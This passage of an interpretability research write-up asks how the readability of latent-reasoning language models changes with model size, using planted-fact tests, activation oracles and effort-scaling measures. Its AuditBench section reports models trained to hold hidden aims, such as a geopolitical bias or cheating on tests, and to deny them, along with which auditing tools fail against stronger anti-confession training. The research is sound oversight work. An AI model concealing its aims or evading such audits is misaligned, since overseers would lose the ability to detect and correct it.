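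Huang and colleagues tested only capability. Moving the loop to the middle of the model raised the score on competition maths from 20.8 to 32.8 per cent. Feeding the text in again at every loop then lowered it to 29.2, but raised the score on a mixed set of reasoning tasks from 48.3 to 54.9. Fitting Jacobian lenses to these models could test whether feeding the text in again is why a lens works over only a loop or two in Huginn. The team also trained versions with 8 billion parameters, of which 0.8 billion are active for each token, so the same code could provide a second size. They didn't vary whether every loop is scored, so testing that would need another pair of models.

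Each rival explanation predicts a different pattern in a completed grid.

| If the main cause is… | …the grid should show |
|---|---|
| Size | Scores fall with each increase in size, for every training signal, even where U stays high |
| Breadth | On the same arithmetic problems, a broadly trained model scores below its arithmetic-only partner |
| Training signal | Large gaps between methods at one size, and little change with size within a method |
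| Disuse | U falls with size but the score holds, and U recovers on harder problems |

Causes can also combine. Greater size might make latent reasoning much harder to interpret in models rewarded only for answers, but no harder in models that learn from written solutions. This would be the most worrying pattern because nearly all the present evidence comes from the second group, where the problem would not appear.

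A complete grid of four model sizes, three levels of task breadth and three training signals has 36 combinations. Training a model and its control three times for each combination would take 216 runs. Starting from one combination and changing one factor at a time would take only 8 combinations and 48 runs, but it wouldn't show how the factors interact. Adding the largest model, trained on the broadest tasks with only rewards, would at least test the worst case.

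### Getting an answer key for broad tasks

In arithmetic, researchers know what the intermediate steps should be. For other tasks, they can arrange this by training the model on invented facts. Suppose its training documents say that Orla Venn lives in Tarsk, and that Tarsk bans cats. When asked whether Venn may keep a cat, the model has to work out the answer through Tarsk, which the question doesn't mention. A reader who finds "Tarsk" in a latent vector can't have copied it from the question. Replacing that vector with one for a town that allows cats should change the answer.

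Planted facts can also test intermediate steps that no single token expresses. For example, Tarsk's rule might be that guests must refuse a gift twice before accepting it. The documents must never link Venn directly to cats or gifts, or the model could learn the answer without the intermediate step.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) use the model's own later writing as an answer key. They have another model split a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second half. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from the hidden states. This method would suit looped models, which still write text, but not CODI, which writes only an answer after its latent vectors.

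The question has to be hard to answer from the text, because otherwise a tool can score well without reading the hidden states. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) compared an oracle with an ordinary language model given the same text. The oracle scored 0.38 (out of 1) at predicting the next token in a chain of thought, and the ordinary model scored 0.30. At predicting the previous token, they scored 0.45 and 0.20. Only the differences, 0.08 and 0.25, are evidence that the hidden states helped. Every test of a tool that produces descriptions needs a comparison like this, since decoders can produce plausible steps that never happened.

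In the largest test with planted answers, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator looks for hidden aims in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each of the 56 versions was trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit to it. The investigator can write up to 25,000 tokens per investigation and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess is right.

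With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which generates many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that use the model's internals helped less, and only with some models. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. For models with the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly less successful. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

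Training made a large difference to success rates at a fixed size. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, though all the models had 70 billion parameters and the same 14 behaviours. Comparing a small model from the first group with a large one from the second would therefore make an effect of training look like an effect of size. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen3 14B, which would allow a rough comparison of sizes within each group.

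They also found that a tool can surface the right evidence without helping the investigator. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A readability score should therefore depend on what the reader concludes.

These exercises need adapting for latent reasoning because the AuditBench models are ordinary transformers, and finding a model's lasting aim is different from following the steps it took to reach one answer. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that develop gradually in training.

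A prediction test can be run without planted facts. One reader studies the latent vectors on some questions and then predicts the model's answers to new ones, and a second reader does the same after seeing only the questions and answers. In the café problem, adding a nut-free cake called the Almond Street tart would show whether the model had only associated almonds with allergies. The best test questions are ones the model gets wrong, because anyone who knows the subject can predict the right answers.

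### Measuring effort instead

A score at fixed effort stops being informative once it reaches zero. A model that needs twice the allowed effort and one that needs a thousand times as much both score zero. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the score, say at 0.8, and measuring the effort E needed to reach it at each size N:

E = E₀ (N / N₀)ᵏ

The exponent k measures how fast a probe's need for labelled examples grows with model size. Suppose a probe needs 1,000 examples to reach a score of 0.8 on a model with 100 million parameters, and 4,000 on one with 1 billion. Then k = log 4 / log 10 ≈ 0.6, and the formula predicts 16,000 examples at 10 billion. If a third measurement shows that the probe needs 40,000, the growth is speeding up.

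An overseer can also use this to estimate how much computation the reading will take. Running an ordinary model once takes computation roughly proportional to its size, so if k is below 1, reading takes less computation relative to running the model as models grow. If k is well above 1, overseers have to use a growing share of their computation for reading, or read less. Karvonen and colleagues' training times for activation oracles give a k of about 1, but the times come from different chips, and the oracles weren't matched for how much they could read.

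When effort is the measure, some content may never reach 0.8, and the result should then be reported as "not reached within the budget". Computing time, labelled examples and expert hours don't convert neatly into one another, so each needs its own k. Insight is the hardest part to count. Wang and Reid got punctuation from Ouro's early loops until they aimed a separate lens at the end of each loop, and nobody could have known beforehand how long that idea would take. With more effort, a probe can also compute the answer itself, so the control must get the same increase.

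Bauer and colleagues' results show how much the choice of target matters. In one test, their oracle had to name a secret word, and it was right 46.6 per cent of the time when asked once. When they asked it ten times and kept only answers it gave at least eight times, 94.3 per cent were right, but only 19.4 per cent of cases produced such an answer. An overseer who wants to act on a reading needs that reliability, but the readability score is higher when more cases are covered.

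The interpretability tool has to stay the same while model size varies. Bauer and colleagues raised their oracle's overall score from 0.244 to 0.435 (where 0 is chance) with the same amount of training data, mostly by using better questions and reading more layers. Someone who used the old oracle on a small model and the new one on a large model could miss a real decline in interpretability. The scoring rule also affects the result. On a test for flattery, an oracle that usually answered "no" got 50 per cent right, no better than chance. Ranking the same cases by how strongly it leaned towards "yes" gave a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

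### What should change the estimate

Retraining the larger Coconut with two latent vectors per written step, like the smaller one, would be inexpensive and could change the estimate a lot. If the larger model regained most of the 49 points, the best evidence for a steep decline would disappear. If the drop remained on problems hard enough to make the model use its vectors, model size would become a much more likely cause.

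Estimates of the growth rate should also rise if k exceeds 1 across three or more sizes of one model family, or if broader training lowers the score on the same arithmetic problems. They should fall if a lens or probe fitted to a small model needs only slight adjustment to work on a larger one, or if readers can predict larger models' mistakes as well as smaller models' with the same effort.

The estimate should hardly change if another model is found to ignore its latent vectors, if a higher logit lens hit rate is reported without a control, or if models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning.
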